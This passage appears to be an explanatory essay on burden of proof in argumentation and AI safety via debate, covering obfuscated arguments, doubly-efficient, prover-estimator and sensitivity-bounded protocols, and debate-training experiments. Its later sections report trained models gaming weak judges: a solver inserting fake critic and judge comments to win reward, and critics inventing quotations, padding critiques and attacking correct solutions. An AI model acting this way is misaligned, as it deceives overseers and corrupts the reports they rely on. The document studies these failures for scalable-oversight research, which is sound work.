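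- An **assumption** stands until the critic questions it, and then the proponent must support it. The assumptions are that she is credible and that her opinion rests on evidence.
- An **exception** defeats the argument, but only if the critic supports it. The exceptions are that she is unreliable and that her opinion conflicts with those of other experts.

The first theory of critical questions is thus right about assumptions, and the second is right about exceptions. Gordon and colleagues treat unreliability as an exception because finding one instance of unreliable behaviour is easier than proving that there has never been any (a "devil's proof").

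They leave the sorting to whoever designs the procedure, and it can be difficult. Bias, for example, could be a matter of credibility or of reliability. Godden and Walton discuss it under credibility, which is an assumption in Carneades, so merely asking about bias would be enough to suspend the virologist's opinion. If bias belongs under reliability, the reviewer needs evidence of it. A developer and a reviewer who adopted the list without noticing the ambiguity could each believe that the other had to go first.

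In Carneades, each disputed statement also has its own standard of proof. The lowest, a scintilla of evidence, requires one argument in favour whose premises hold. A stricter one requires an argument in favour that outranks every surviving argument against. The strictest requires that no argument against survives.

Gordon and colleagues separate the burden of production from the burden of persuasion by letting the standard of proof change during a dispute. When an accused killer pleads self-defence, their model first requires only a scintilla of evidence, then applies another standard once the accused has produced it. If the two sides then have equally good witnesses, the plea succeeds in a criminal trial but would fail in a civil one. Gordon and colleagues mention O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in a criminal trial but later lost a civil case about the same killing.

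Carneades shows who is ahead at any moment, and it treats a statement as settled once a decision-maker has accepted or rejected it. But Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave out any rule for ending a dispute.

### Why the last speaker wins

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed studying arguments without looking inside them at all. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first attacks the second. Three arguments are enough to show how this works:

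- **A:** The virologist says that the model would not help a novice, so it would not.
- **B:** The virologist owns shares in the developer, so her word is not enough.
- **C:** She sold those shares before the test.

C → B → A

Prakken and Sartor use a rule to find out which arguments survive. An argument is "in" if every argument that attacks it is "out", and "out" if at least one argument that attacks it is "in".

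At first there is only A. Nothing attacks it, so it is in. The reviewer adds B. Nothing attacks B, so B is in and A is out. The developer has lost the point for now, even though nobody has shown that the virologist is wrong. The developer then adds C. Nothing attacks C, so C is in, B is out, and A is in again.

The reviewer can reply with argument D, that the virologist sold the shares to her husband. Then D is in, C is out, B is in, and A is out. In a single chain like this, A is in whenever an even number of arguments follow it, so the side that makes the last argument wins.

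A critic can also attack A in many places at once, and A survives only if the proponent defeats every attack. Suppose the proponent has a 99% chance of defeating any one attack, and the attacks are independent. The chance of defeating 100 attacks is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a critic who makes 100 poor attacks would win about 63% of the time.

Prakken and Sartor also build the burden of persuasion into the logic. The proponent's argument must be stronger than the critic's attack, so the attack succeeds if the two are equally strong.

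The critic's advantage comes from how the logic is applied to real disputes, not from the logic itself. Prakken and Sartor first describe a game in which both sides must build their arguments from a fixed stock of facts. If both sides play as well as possible and an attack still goes unanswered, the facts contain no answer and the claim should fail. In a real dispute, either side can bring in new facts, so an attack may be unanswered only because the developer has not yet answered it, but the arguments get the same labels as they would if no answer existed.

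Courts deal with this by making some moves final. When a judge rules that the accused has produced too little evidence of self-defence, Prakken and Sartor treat the ruling as an attacking argument that the procedure forbids anyone to attack, so it stands and ends that branch of the dispute. The proponent and opponent can also switch roles from one point to the next, as when the defendant in the contract case pleads insanity. If a rule made a reviewer who alleges bias the proponent on that point, the reviewer would gain much less by alleging it.

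### Who decides that a doubt has a reason behind it?

The default-and-challenge view seems to offer a simpler remedy, since it lets the proponent ignore a critic who has no reason for her doubts, but somebody has to decide which doubts have reasons behind them. Suppose the reviewer objects that the virologist spent only two hours with the model. The developer replies that two hours is normal, so this is no reason to doubt the virologist. They are now arguing about whether the reviewer has a reason, and each can insist that the other carry the burden of proof. If the reviewer must defend every reason, and then every reason for that reason, the developer can keep asking "why?" endlessly, which is the problem the view was supposed to solve.

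So a critic who calls a doubt reasonable needs to support that judgement. The legal burden of production is a good model. The critic brings a little evidence, someone other than the two parties decides once whether it is enough, and the dispute returns to the original claim. This prevents a regress because that person has the authority to settle whether the doubt is reasonable. Williams and Brandom rely instead on speakers' shared sense of which doubts are reasonable. That works for everyday claims, such as those about black dogs, but a developer and an outside reviewer may have no such shared sense about a new kind of test.

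The threshold for requiring an answer should usually be low, because a bad challenge takes the proponent only one reply to answer, while excluding a good one may lead the judge to approve a dangerous model. The case for a low threshold is weaker if the critic can bring unlimited challenges, since the work of replying then grows while the chance that the next challenge is good probably falls.

The threshold also should not depend on whether the doubt turns out to be right. Wilma's question about arsenic had a published basis. In December 2010, a NASA-funded team reported bacteria that could use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Other laboratories contradicted the finding in 2012, and the journal *Science* retracted the paper in 2025, but Bruce still owed Wilma an answer in 2011. A sensible test is whether the doubt is specific enough to check. Safety engineers want the same from a "defeater",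 their term for a specific reason to doubt a claim.

A harder problem for the default-and-challenge view is that a critic may have no specific reason for her challenge because the proponent has shown her nothing. Macagno, in a commentary on a paper by van Laar, argues that criticising a position presupposes an implicit reason that the critic can state and defend. But sometimes her only reason is "I haven't seen the test logs". If that doesn't count, a developer can protect its claims from challenge by keeping the logs secret. It should count whenever the proponent holds the evidence, because a claim deserves to stand by default only if critics have had a fair chance to find something wrong with it. Burdine, similarly, could demand her employer's documents.

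Some AI systems already have an adjudicator that decides whether challenges succeed. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, in which several AI agents argue about questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Each agent holds a main thesis and a set of supporting claims, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The agents challenge each other's claims, and a separate AI adjudicator scores the challenger and the defender in every exchange. A side wins if its score is higher by at least a set margin. Otherwise the verdict is "unresolved".

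With a margin of 0.1, for example, the verdict is unresolved if the challenger scores 0.62 and the defender scores 0.58. A defender who loses an exchange must weaken the belief in some way, but after an unresolved verdict the defender only has to record an uncertainty, which doesn't change the strength of anything. The belief therefore stands by default, and the challenger bears the burden of persuasion, although Giovannelli and Kent don't describe it in those terms.

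The strength of the thesis is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. With four claims at 0.8, the thesis has a strength of 0.64. It stays at 0.64 if a challenger contests all four claims and each verdict is unresolved. If the defender adds five more claims of the same strength, it rises to 0.72. Both the number of challenges per round and the number of rounds are fixed. These limits prevent endless objections, but the formula rewards an agent for making more claims than its opponents can challenge.

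The verdicts also depend heavily on what the adjudicator counts as a good reason. An agent with an empiricist outlook debated free will with one that believed in the supernatural, ten times under each scoring setting. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic, and its opponent did better when the adjudicator scored only ethics, although the agents had made similar arguments.

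It is fine for a debate about free will to end unresolved. But if the thesis were that a model is safe to release, someone would still have to decide whether to release it, and CHAL's rule would leave the safety claim at full strength while every objection to it remained unresolved.

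## Who must prove what in an AI debate?

CHAL's adjudicator may declare an exchange unresolved. Most research on AI debate can't allow this, because it is meant to train models by rewarding the winning side, which requires a result every time. The rules must therefore specify who loses when neither side can find the flaw in an argument. Computer scientists have proposed several such rules since 2018.

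*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is the original proposal. Two models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or weather, and a model that suddenly switches to Hawaii loses. This rules out one form of flooding, because a critic whose objection fails cannot move on to another.

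A mathematical example shows the critic's burden most clearly. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The proponent must also say how many there are below 500,000, which fixes the number in the upper half. At least one half must be wrong, and the critic has to say which. The proponent then splits that half in two, the critic again says which part is wrong, and they repeat this until a single number remains after 20 rounds. The judge only has to do some arithmetic and check whether that one number is prime, instead of testing a million.

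A critic who picks a half with no error will lose, because the proponent can tell the truth from then on. So the critic has to know where the flaw is in every round. In their theory, Irving and colleagues assumed that both models have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic always knows. Debate can then settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after an astronomical amount of time. Real models have limits, and the proposal also rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues left the question of where this is true to experiments.

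### False arguments that neither side can refute

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that somebody made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. Finding the factors is so hard that much of the world's encryption relies on nobody being able to do it. A dishonest proponent claims that RSA-2048 is prime. In the version in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the proponent divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains an actual factor.

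Suppose there are ten intervals covering every number up to the square root. The smaller prime must be in one of them, so nine of the ten claims are true and one is false. The critic knows this but can only guess which claim is false. If it guesses right, the proponent divides that interval into ten more, and the critic has to guess again. Reaching the prime would take about 300 lucky guesses in a row. A critic that could choose correctly every time could factor RSA-2048, which neither model can do. The proponent doesn't know where the error is either, and doesn't need to. This is a very efficient form of flooding, because a few short sentences commit the critic to a search it could never finish.

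The judge could instead side with a critic who says, "There is an error somewhere, but I can't tell where." But a dishonest critic can say that about any long argument, including a correct one. Barnes and Christiano stress that the two situations look almost the same to the judge. One side trusts a long argument, the other doesn't, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. The judge will therefore accept long false arguments if the critic bears the burden of persuasion, and reject long true ones if the proponent bears it.

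The trick also applies beyond arguments about intervals and factors, which a judge might learn to distrust. To defend a false claim F, the proponent picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for two sub-claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false. The proponent can split each sub-claim in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 sub-claims, of which 1,023 are true. Honest arguments can look just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two, each with around 20 to 30 claims and much of the argument still to come. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

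### Making the proponent write out every step

One remedy is to forbid steps that nobody can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol in which the proponent writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a human to judge. The critic can name one step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The critic wins if the step is wrong, and the proponent wins if it is right or if the critic names none.

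This places a heavy burden of production on the proponent. The critic's burden is light but precise. It must make what van Laar and Krabbe call a bound challenge and cannot just ask "Are you sure?" The theory assumes that both models can predict how a human would judge any single step, so an honest critic can meet this burden by reading through the argument to find the error. The RSA trick stops working because a human can't tell by looking whether a huge interval contains a factor, so the proponent would have to write out a check of every number in it.

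If the written argument has T steps, an honest model needs only slightly more than T steps of work to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. For example, a person checking a legal contract would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

Human judges don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version in which the proponent predicts how people would vote. Suppose the proponent is a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves one study out because it predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this, human raters vote on the study, and the proponent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of votes depends on K, which measures how much small errors in these predictions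 can change the final answer. If K stays constant as arguments get longer, so does the number of votes, but that number can still be large. With K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million votes on the disputed step, so a practical version could offer only a much weaker guarantee.

When people's answers are fixed, the judge has very little to read, according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). If the proponent writes out a calculation with a million yes-or-no operations, the critic needs 20 bits to say which one is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, the disputed result and its two inputs, or 23 bits in all. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit. The model gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so the result covers the judge's effort but not the effort of finding the error.

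The burden on the proponent limits this approach. A model may reach a correct conclusion from patterns it learned from an enormous amount of text, much as an experienced doctor recognises a disease at sight. An argument for that conclusion in steps a human could check might be as long as all the text the model learned from. The proponent would then fail its burden of production even though it was right. The proponent could instead summarise its argument and expand only the part that the critic challenges, but the critic would then have to choose among summaries it cannot check, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

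### Asking the critic for odds instead of errors

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the proponent has to find a flaw in those estimates. The debate goes like this:

1. The proponent answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the answer is yes. The proponent gets a small initial payment, which is larger on average the more this probability favours its answer.
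2. The proponent says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to fail together. These imply a new probability for the claim itself.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that the proponent predicted, the proponent gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the proponent loses points. The critic's score is always the reverse.
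5. The proponent picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the process with that one.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the critic's new estimate.

In the ten-interval example, the critic says that RSA-2048 is almost certainly not prime, and that each interval has a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. Whichever interval the proponent picks will probably contain no factor, so the critic's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the proponent splits that interval into ten again, the critic's next estimate will be off by about one point. The proponent can't gain much from such small misestimates, and it got almost no initial reward because the critic doubted the answer from the start. So the proponent no longer gains by hiding an error so well that nobody can find it.

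A dishonest critic can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose the proponent correctly claims that all ten of a system's safeguards work. The critic replies that exactly one is broken and that each is equally likely to be the broken one. The critic is then certain that the claim is false, but still gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working. Whichever safeguard the proponent picks, it can prove only that the critic's estimate is off by ten percentage points, a small error.

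The protocol therefore works only for arguments that small doubts cannot overturn. A split is **ρ-stable** (rho-stable) if the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρ × ε whenever the chance of error in each sub-claim is at most ε, however the errors occur together. In the safeguards example, a 10% chance of error in each sub-claim produced a 100% chance of error in the conclusion, so ρ is 10. The points on offer grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so an honest proponent who eventually exposes a bad estimate earns back what it lost earlier. If the argument is less stable than the rules assume, those later gains may be too small and the honest proponent may lose.

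Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". Without it, the protocol may reject true claims, but debaters still gain nothing on average by making false ones. The protocol resolves the dilemma about long arguments by placing the burden of persuasion on the proponent. Stability limits how many true arguments fail as a result. The proponent needs only one stable way to support a claim, even if all the others are fragile.

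With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest proponent scores at least 1/256 on average. A proponent that answers only half the questions correctly scores at most half that, plus a small margin that the critic can shrink by doing more work. Training can therefore favour honesty, although the difference in scores is small.

The first version of the main theorem, from 2025, was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the chance of error in each sub-claim taken alone. This version still has some weaknesses. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The critic's best strategy depends on the proponent's, so during training the critic has to adapt each time the proponent changes.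 The bound on the critic's work grows roughly eightfold with each additional sub-claim in a split, so ten sub-claims multiply it by about a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy for the critic exists, but constructing it by the proof's method would require already knowing the right answers, so the protocol works only if training can find such a strategy.

### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

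Three of the people who corrected the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe it. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, on the number of levels d, and on a limit to how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The proponent answers the question.
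2. The proponent splits its claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If these answers don't yield the claim under the agreed rule, the proponent loses.
3. The critic calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If it is over the limit, the proponent loses.
4. Otherwise the critic draws one sub-claim at random, using odds that come from the same calculation, and the debate goes back to step 2 with that sub-claim alone.
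5. After d levels, the judge answers the one sub-claim that is left. If the judge agrees with the proponent, the proponent wins, and if not, the critic does.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has written a social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the agent says that 66 meet both conditions. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers meet them, so the agent has given a false answer about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has a chance of at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, of finding a false answer.

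Now suppose the proponent says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false answer would make the conclusion wrong, and a random draw might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The critic can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proponent loses without anyone reading a paper.

The measure of sensitivity is called **fractional block sensitivity**, and it turns out to be the same quantity as the ρ in the definition of stability. Call a set of sub-claims *critical* if reversing the answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, which may be zero but not negative, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total weight:

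ρ = the minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where q is the number of sub-claims

In the first example, every critical set contains at least 17 of the 66 papers, so a weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With a very large number of papers and two thirds claimed true, ρ is 4. In the second example, each of the 50 papers is a critical set by itself, so each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If all q sub-claims must hold, reversing any one reverses the conclusion, so ρ is q.

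The critic draws each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ, so it is most likely to draw those on which the conclusion depends most. It only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and does not have to know, or even suspect, which answers are false.

### Why an honest proponent wins and a false claim gets caught

An honest proponent wins whatever the critic does, provided it can answer every sub-claim it puts forward and knows a way of splitting the claim that stays under the limit at every level. Its answers are all true, so they yield the true conclusion under the agreed rule, and it passes step 2. It passes step 3 because it chose a split under the limit. Whichever sub-claim the critic then draws, the proponent's answer is true, so the same reasoning applies at the next level. At the end, the judge agrees with the proponent.

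If the proponent's claim is false, at least one of its answers to the sub-claims must also be false, since true answers would have produced the true conclusion. Reversing all the false answers would make every answer true and so reverse the conclusion, so the set of false answers is critical and has a total weight of at least 1. The total weight of all the sub-claims is at most the limit, written ρ from here on. The critic therefore draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

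The proponent then has to defend a false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. The chance that the critic draws a false answer at all d levels, so that the judge sees one at the end, is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ⁻ᵈ

If the proponent breaks a rule, it loses sooner. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. This probability is low, but the judge can raise it by repeating the debate with new random draws and rejecting the claim if the proponent ever loses. The chance of missing a false claim in n debates is at most (1 − ρ⁻ᵈ)ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 191 debates.

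| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | ρ | Debates needed to catch a false claim 95% of the time, with three levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of 3 is enough, and the proponent says that all 3 are true | 1 | 1 |
| A majority is needed, and the proponent says that two thirds are true | about 4 | 191 |
| A majority is needed, and the proponent says that 50 of 99 are true | 50 | about 374,000 |
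| All 99 must be true | 99 | about 2.9 million |

If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels of splitting produce 970,299 questions at the bottom. When two thirds of the answers support the conclusion, the judge can reach a reliable verdict after looking at 191 of them, drawn at random. But when every sub-claim must hold, drawing at random takes longer than answering every question once.

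The first row of the table shows how a developer could use this. A safety claim that depends on 99 precautions all working is as fragile as an argument can be, because a single failure makes it false. If three precautions would each be sufficient alone, the claim is false only when all three have failed, so checking any one of them exposes the error. The critic's task therefore gets easier as the developer adds evidence for the same conclusion, and harder with each added precaution that must work.

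This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. The critic's best strategy also stays the same whatever the proponent does, which should make training more stable. The drawback is again that some true claims lose. A mathematical proof fails if any of its steps fails, so a long one could never stay under a low limit. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the other sub-claims.

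### Why the critic cannot stall

In the argument about the virologist's shares, whoever spoke last was winning, and either side could always add another reply. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic makes one choice per level, either to object that the split is too sensitive or to draw a sub-claim. An objection to sensitivity is a calculation that others can check. For the 50 papers out of 99, the critic only has to point out that any one of the 50 could overturn the majority by itself. With three levels, the critic makes three choices and the judge then answers one question. The critic cannot ask for more evidence or return to a sub-claim it passed over. An honest proponent wins however badly the critic chooses.

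Earlier rules left more room for delay. Barnes and Christiano noticed that if a random draw decides which debater chooses the next question, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question on its turns, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. They required debaters to give up a small part of their score to continue, and the debate ended if neither was willing. A fixed number of levels also limits delay, and nobody has to decide how large the deduction should be.

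Flooding the debate with claims doesn't help the proponent either. In CHAL, an agent could strengthen its thesis by adding claims faster than its opponents could contest them. Here, each additional sub-claim that has to be true raises ρ, and a proponent who adds too many loses at once.

The critic only performs a calculation and a random draw, so the judge may not need one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without a critic in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate relies on two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful, and that real models may not meet this condition. In their protocols, a single proponent carries out a calculation that uses many human judgements, and the judge checks a random sample of those judgements. Suppose the result would stay the same even if 10% of the judgements were wrong. A false result then requires more than 10% to be wrong, and 29 random checks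 will find at least one wrong judgement 95% of the time.

The judge must also make sure that the proponent asked the right questions, which takes elaborate cryptography, and everyone has to fix the whole calculation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues' proponent can decide how to split a claim as the debate proceeds. Even without a critic, the argument still has to be robust. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depended on every judgement being right, the judge would have to check them all.

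### Could a better protocol handle fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can use far fewer human judgements than theirs. If an argument has d levels, every split in it has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the judge and an honest critic, working together, are to be wrong with probability at most ε, they need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements. For three levels and a 5% error rate, this minimum is 58 when ρ is 4 and 112,500 when ρ is 50. Their protocol uses about 3.3 times the minimum in both cases.

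The proof starts with a true argument and a checker who looks at m of the answers at the bottom of it. In a sensitive argument, many sets of answers could each overturn the conclusion, and the checker can't look at all of them. For at least one of these sets, the probability that the checker looks at any of it is at most m/ρᵈ. If the answers in that set had been different, the conclusion would have been false, but the checker would probably have seen the same things and reached the same verdict.

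The count includes judgements that the critic predicts for itself, so the result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge looks at very little but the critic has to go through every step.

The most important assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn a person's answer to a question is to ask them or predict it. Li and colleagues also assume that all the questions at the bottom are different. Real judgements are often connected. For example, a reader who learns that a laboratory faked one paper will doubt its others. A protocol that exploited such connections might need fewer judgements than the theorem allows. In the extreme case where all the answers follow a simple enough formula (a polynomial of low degree), Chen and colleagues need only one judgement. Nobody has shown that human judgement has such a structure, and Li and colleagues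 think it implausible that a protocol could in effect read the code behind it.

The theorems about fragile arguments also assume that the judge answers correctly. If the judge makes a random mistake on 1% of questions, an honest proponent has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The judge could then no longer reject a claim after a single loss, and would have to run more debates and compare the number of losses with the number expected from mistakes alone.

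Running more debates does not correct mistakes that people make consistently. In these theorems, a claim counts as true if it follows, under the agreed rule, from what people would say about the questions at the bottom of a debate, so a shared bias changes which claims count as true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore lists good human input among its assumptions. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, worries in particular about using debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If the judges share that optimism, an honest proponent could win every debate about a scheme that doesn't work.

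## What happens when AI critics are trained to win?

Theorems about debate usually assume that the debaters play as well as possible, but trained debaters do whatever has earned them rewards so far. A critic can earn a reward by exposing a real error or by convincing the judge of one that doesn't exist, and only experiments can show which it learns to do.

In early experiments, short debates did not help human judges, and in later ones, debate helped mostly when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that training the debaters could also make judges more accurate.

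### Training with and without a critic

The clearest evidence about training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both the solver (the proponent), which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to their votes. For example, if the solver got six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

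The judge did not change during training and could solve only about two thirds of the problems on its own. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because they wanted to imitate tasks where nobody knows the answers.

In a comparison run without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. It began adding fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The solver answered 128 instead of the correct 704 because it overlooked that the secretary might already have typed the last letter, or might receive it later in the afternoon. It also added a comment that the critic could find no flaws, though there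 was no critic, and the judge accepted the answer.

With a real critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. A model rewarded with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on a task without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

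In preliminary runs, debate did no better than training without a critic if the rules allowed a draw, or if the critic did not learn alongside the solver.

The experiment measured only final answers, which makes the critic's job harder than in the theorems. In doubly-efficient debate, the proponent loses if a single step is wrong. In the experiment, a solution with a wrong step may still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepts the critic's point has to work out the answer as well. Similarly, when a developer's safety argument turns out to contain a flaw, a regulator can refuse the release on that ground alone or do the much greater work of finding out whether the model is safe anyway.

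### Instructions to the judge as burden rules

Some of the judge's written instructions were effectively rules about the burden of proof. A solver could use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. The judge decided which results were more advanced than that, and was told to count the whole solution as incorrect if it cited one without proving it in full.

Familiar facts were thus presumed true, while a solver who relied on advanced results had the burden of production and needed to supply proofs. The instructions include a warning that a solver might cite results that don't exist, which a weak judge would struggle to notice. The drawback is that a solver who reaches the right answer by using a real theorem without proving it should lose. A regulator could adopt a similar rule for safety disputes, such as treating any claim that rests on unpublished test results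 as unsupported. Developers could then no longer win by citing evidence that nobody else can check, but the regulator would also reject some safe models.

The instructions were less clear about the burden of persuasion. The judge had to name a winner and had no rule to follow when undecided. Averaging eight votes reduced the problem, because an undecided judge might split them four to four and give each side half the reward, but a decision about whether to release a model can't be split this way.

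Instructions to the critic had much less effect. One prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest possible case against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both prompts. The judge's votes determined its reward, so it gained nothing by helping the solver win. A duty of candour has little effect unless critics are penalised for breaking it.

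The rewards could also override instructions. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned to solve the problems correctly because that was the easier way to win votes.

### The critic that won almost every time

In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic's critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost all problems because the judge tended to trust longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy collapsed. This differs from flooding in that the critic was overwhelming the judge rather than its opponent, since the solver had no right of reply.

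The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward if it went over. The solver's first answer had no limit, and the critic could still reason privately at any length. The word limits restored the balance, and peak accuracy was similar under all three. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated again, though the solver's accuracy held up.

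A short critique can be enough if it identifies a specific error. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver had to find the minimum value of an expression. Its answer assumed that a sum could fall to about 3.6. The critic pointed out that a cubic equation in the solution needed three positive roots but had only one real root at that value. The judge checked this and ruled against the solver.

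Other errors take longer to explain, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a word limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle one. This drawback could be worse in a safety dispute, where a reviewer who thinks a test underestimated a model may need to describe the test, explain what it missed and say how a better one would work. The mathematics results give little guidance on how many words that should take.

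Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to going second. The critic sees the solution before writing its critique, while the solver has to prepare for any objection the critic might choose. The solver must therefore be "overwhelmingly convincing" from the start, which in effect gives it a heavy burden of persuasion even though no rule assigns it one.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious critiques. The critic condemned correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a version where the critic spoke last, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

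The solver could improve even as the judge got worse because the solver learns from differences in reward. If the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average, so training still favours them. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critique and the verdict, so they don't mind much if the critic lies.

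A regulator who uses a debate to decide whether to allow a release relies on the verdict itself. With those error rates, four out of five safe models would stay off the market. Debate can therefore work well as a training method even if its verdicts are useless for settling a dispute about safety.

### Does a right of reply help?

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own. Against this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

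Letting the solver reply made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and made the solver almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, a reply brought no extra benefit.

In one of these debates, the critic asked the judge to look carefully at how the solver had calculated a derivative, but didn't say what was wrong. This is close to what van Laar and Krabbe call a pure challenge. The solver answered that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. The solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its replies.

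A simpler remedy for invented quotations would be to have a computer check each one against the original before the judge sees it. The solver could then use its reply to answer real objections.

When each side may reply, the debate also needs a way to end. A losing debater could concede, but AI debaters are poor at noticing that they are losing. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten AI models of the time hold 60 debates on public policy and privately estimate their chances of winning after each of three speeches. The motions set out what each side had to prove, and the judging criteria penalised arguments that a side had left unanswered. Even so, the average estimate rose from 73% after the first speech to 83% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves more than a 75% chance. When the researchers had models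 debate copies of themselves and told them their chance was exactly 50%, the average estimate still rose to 57%.

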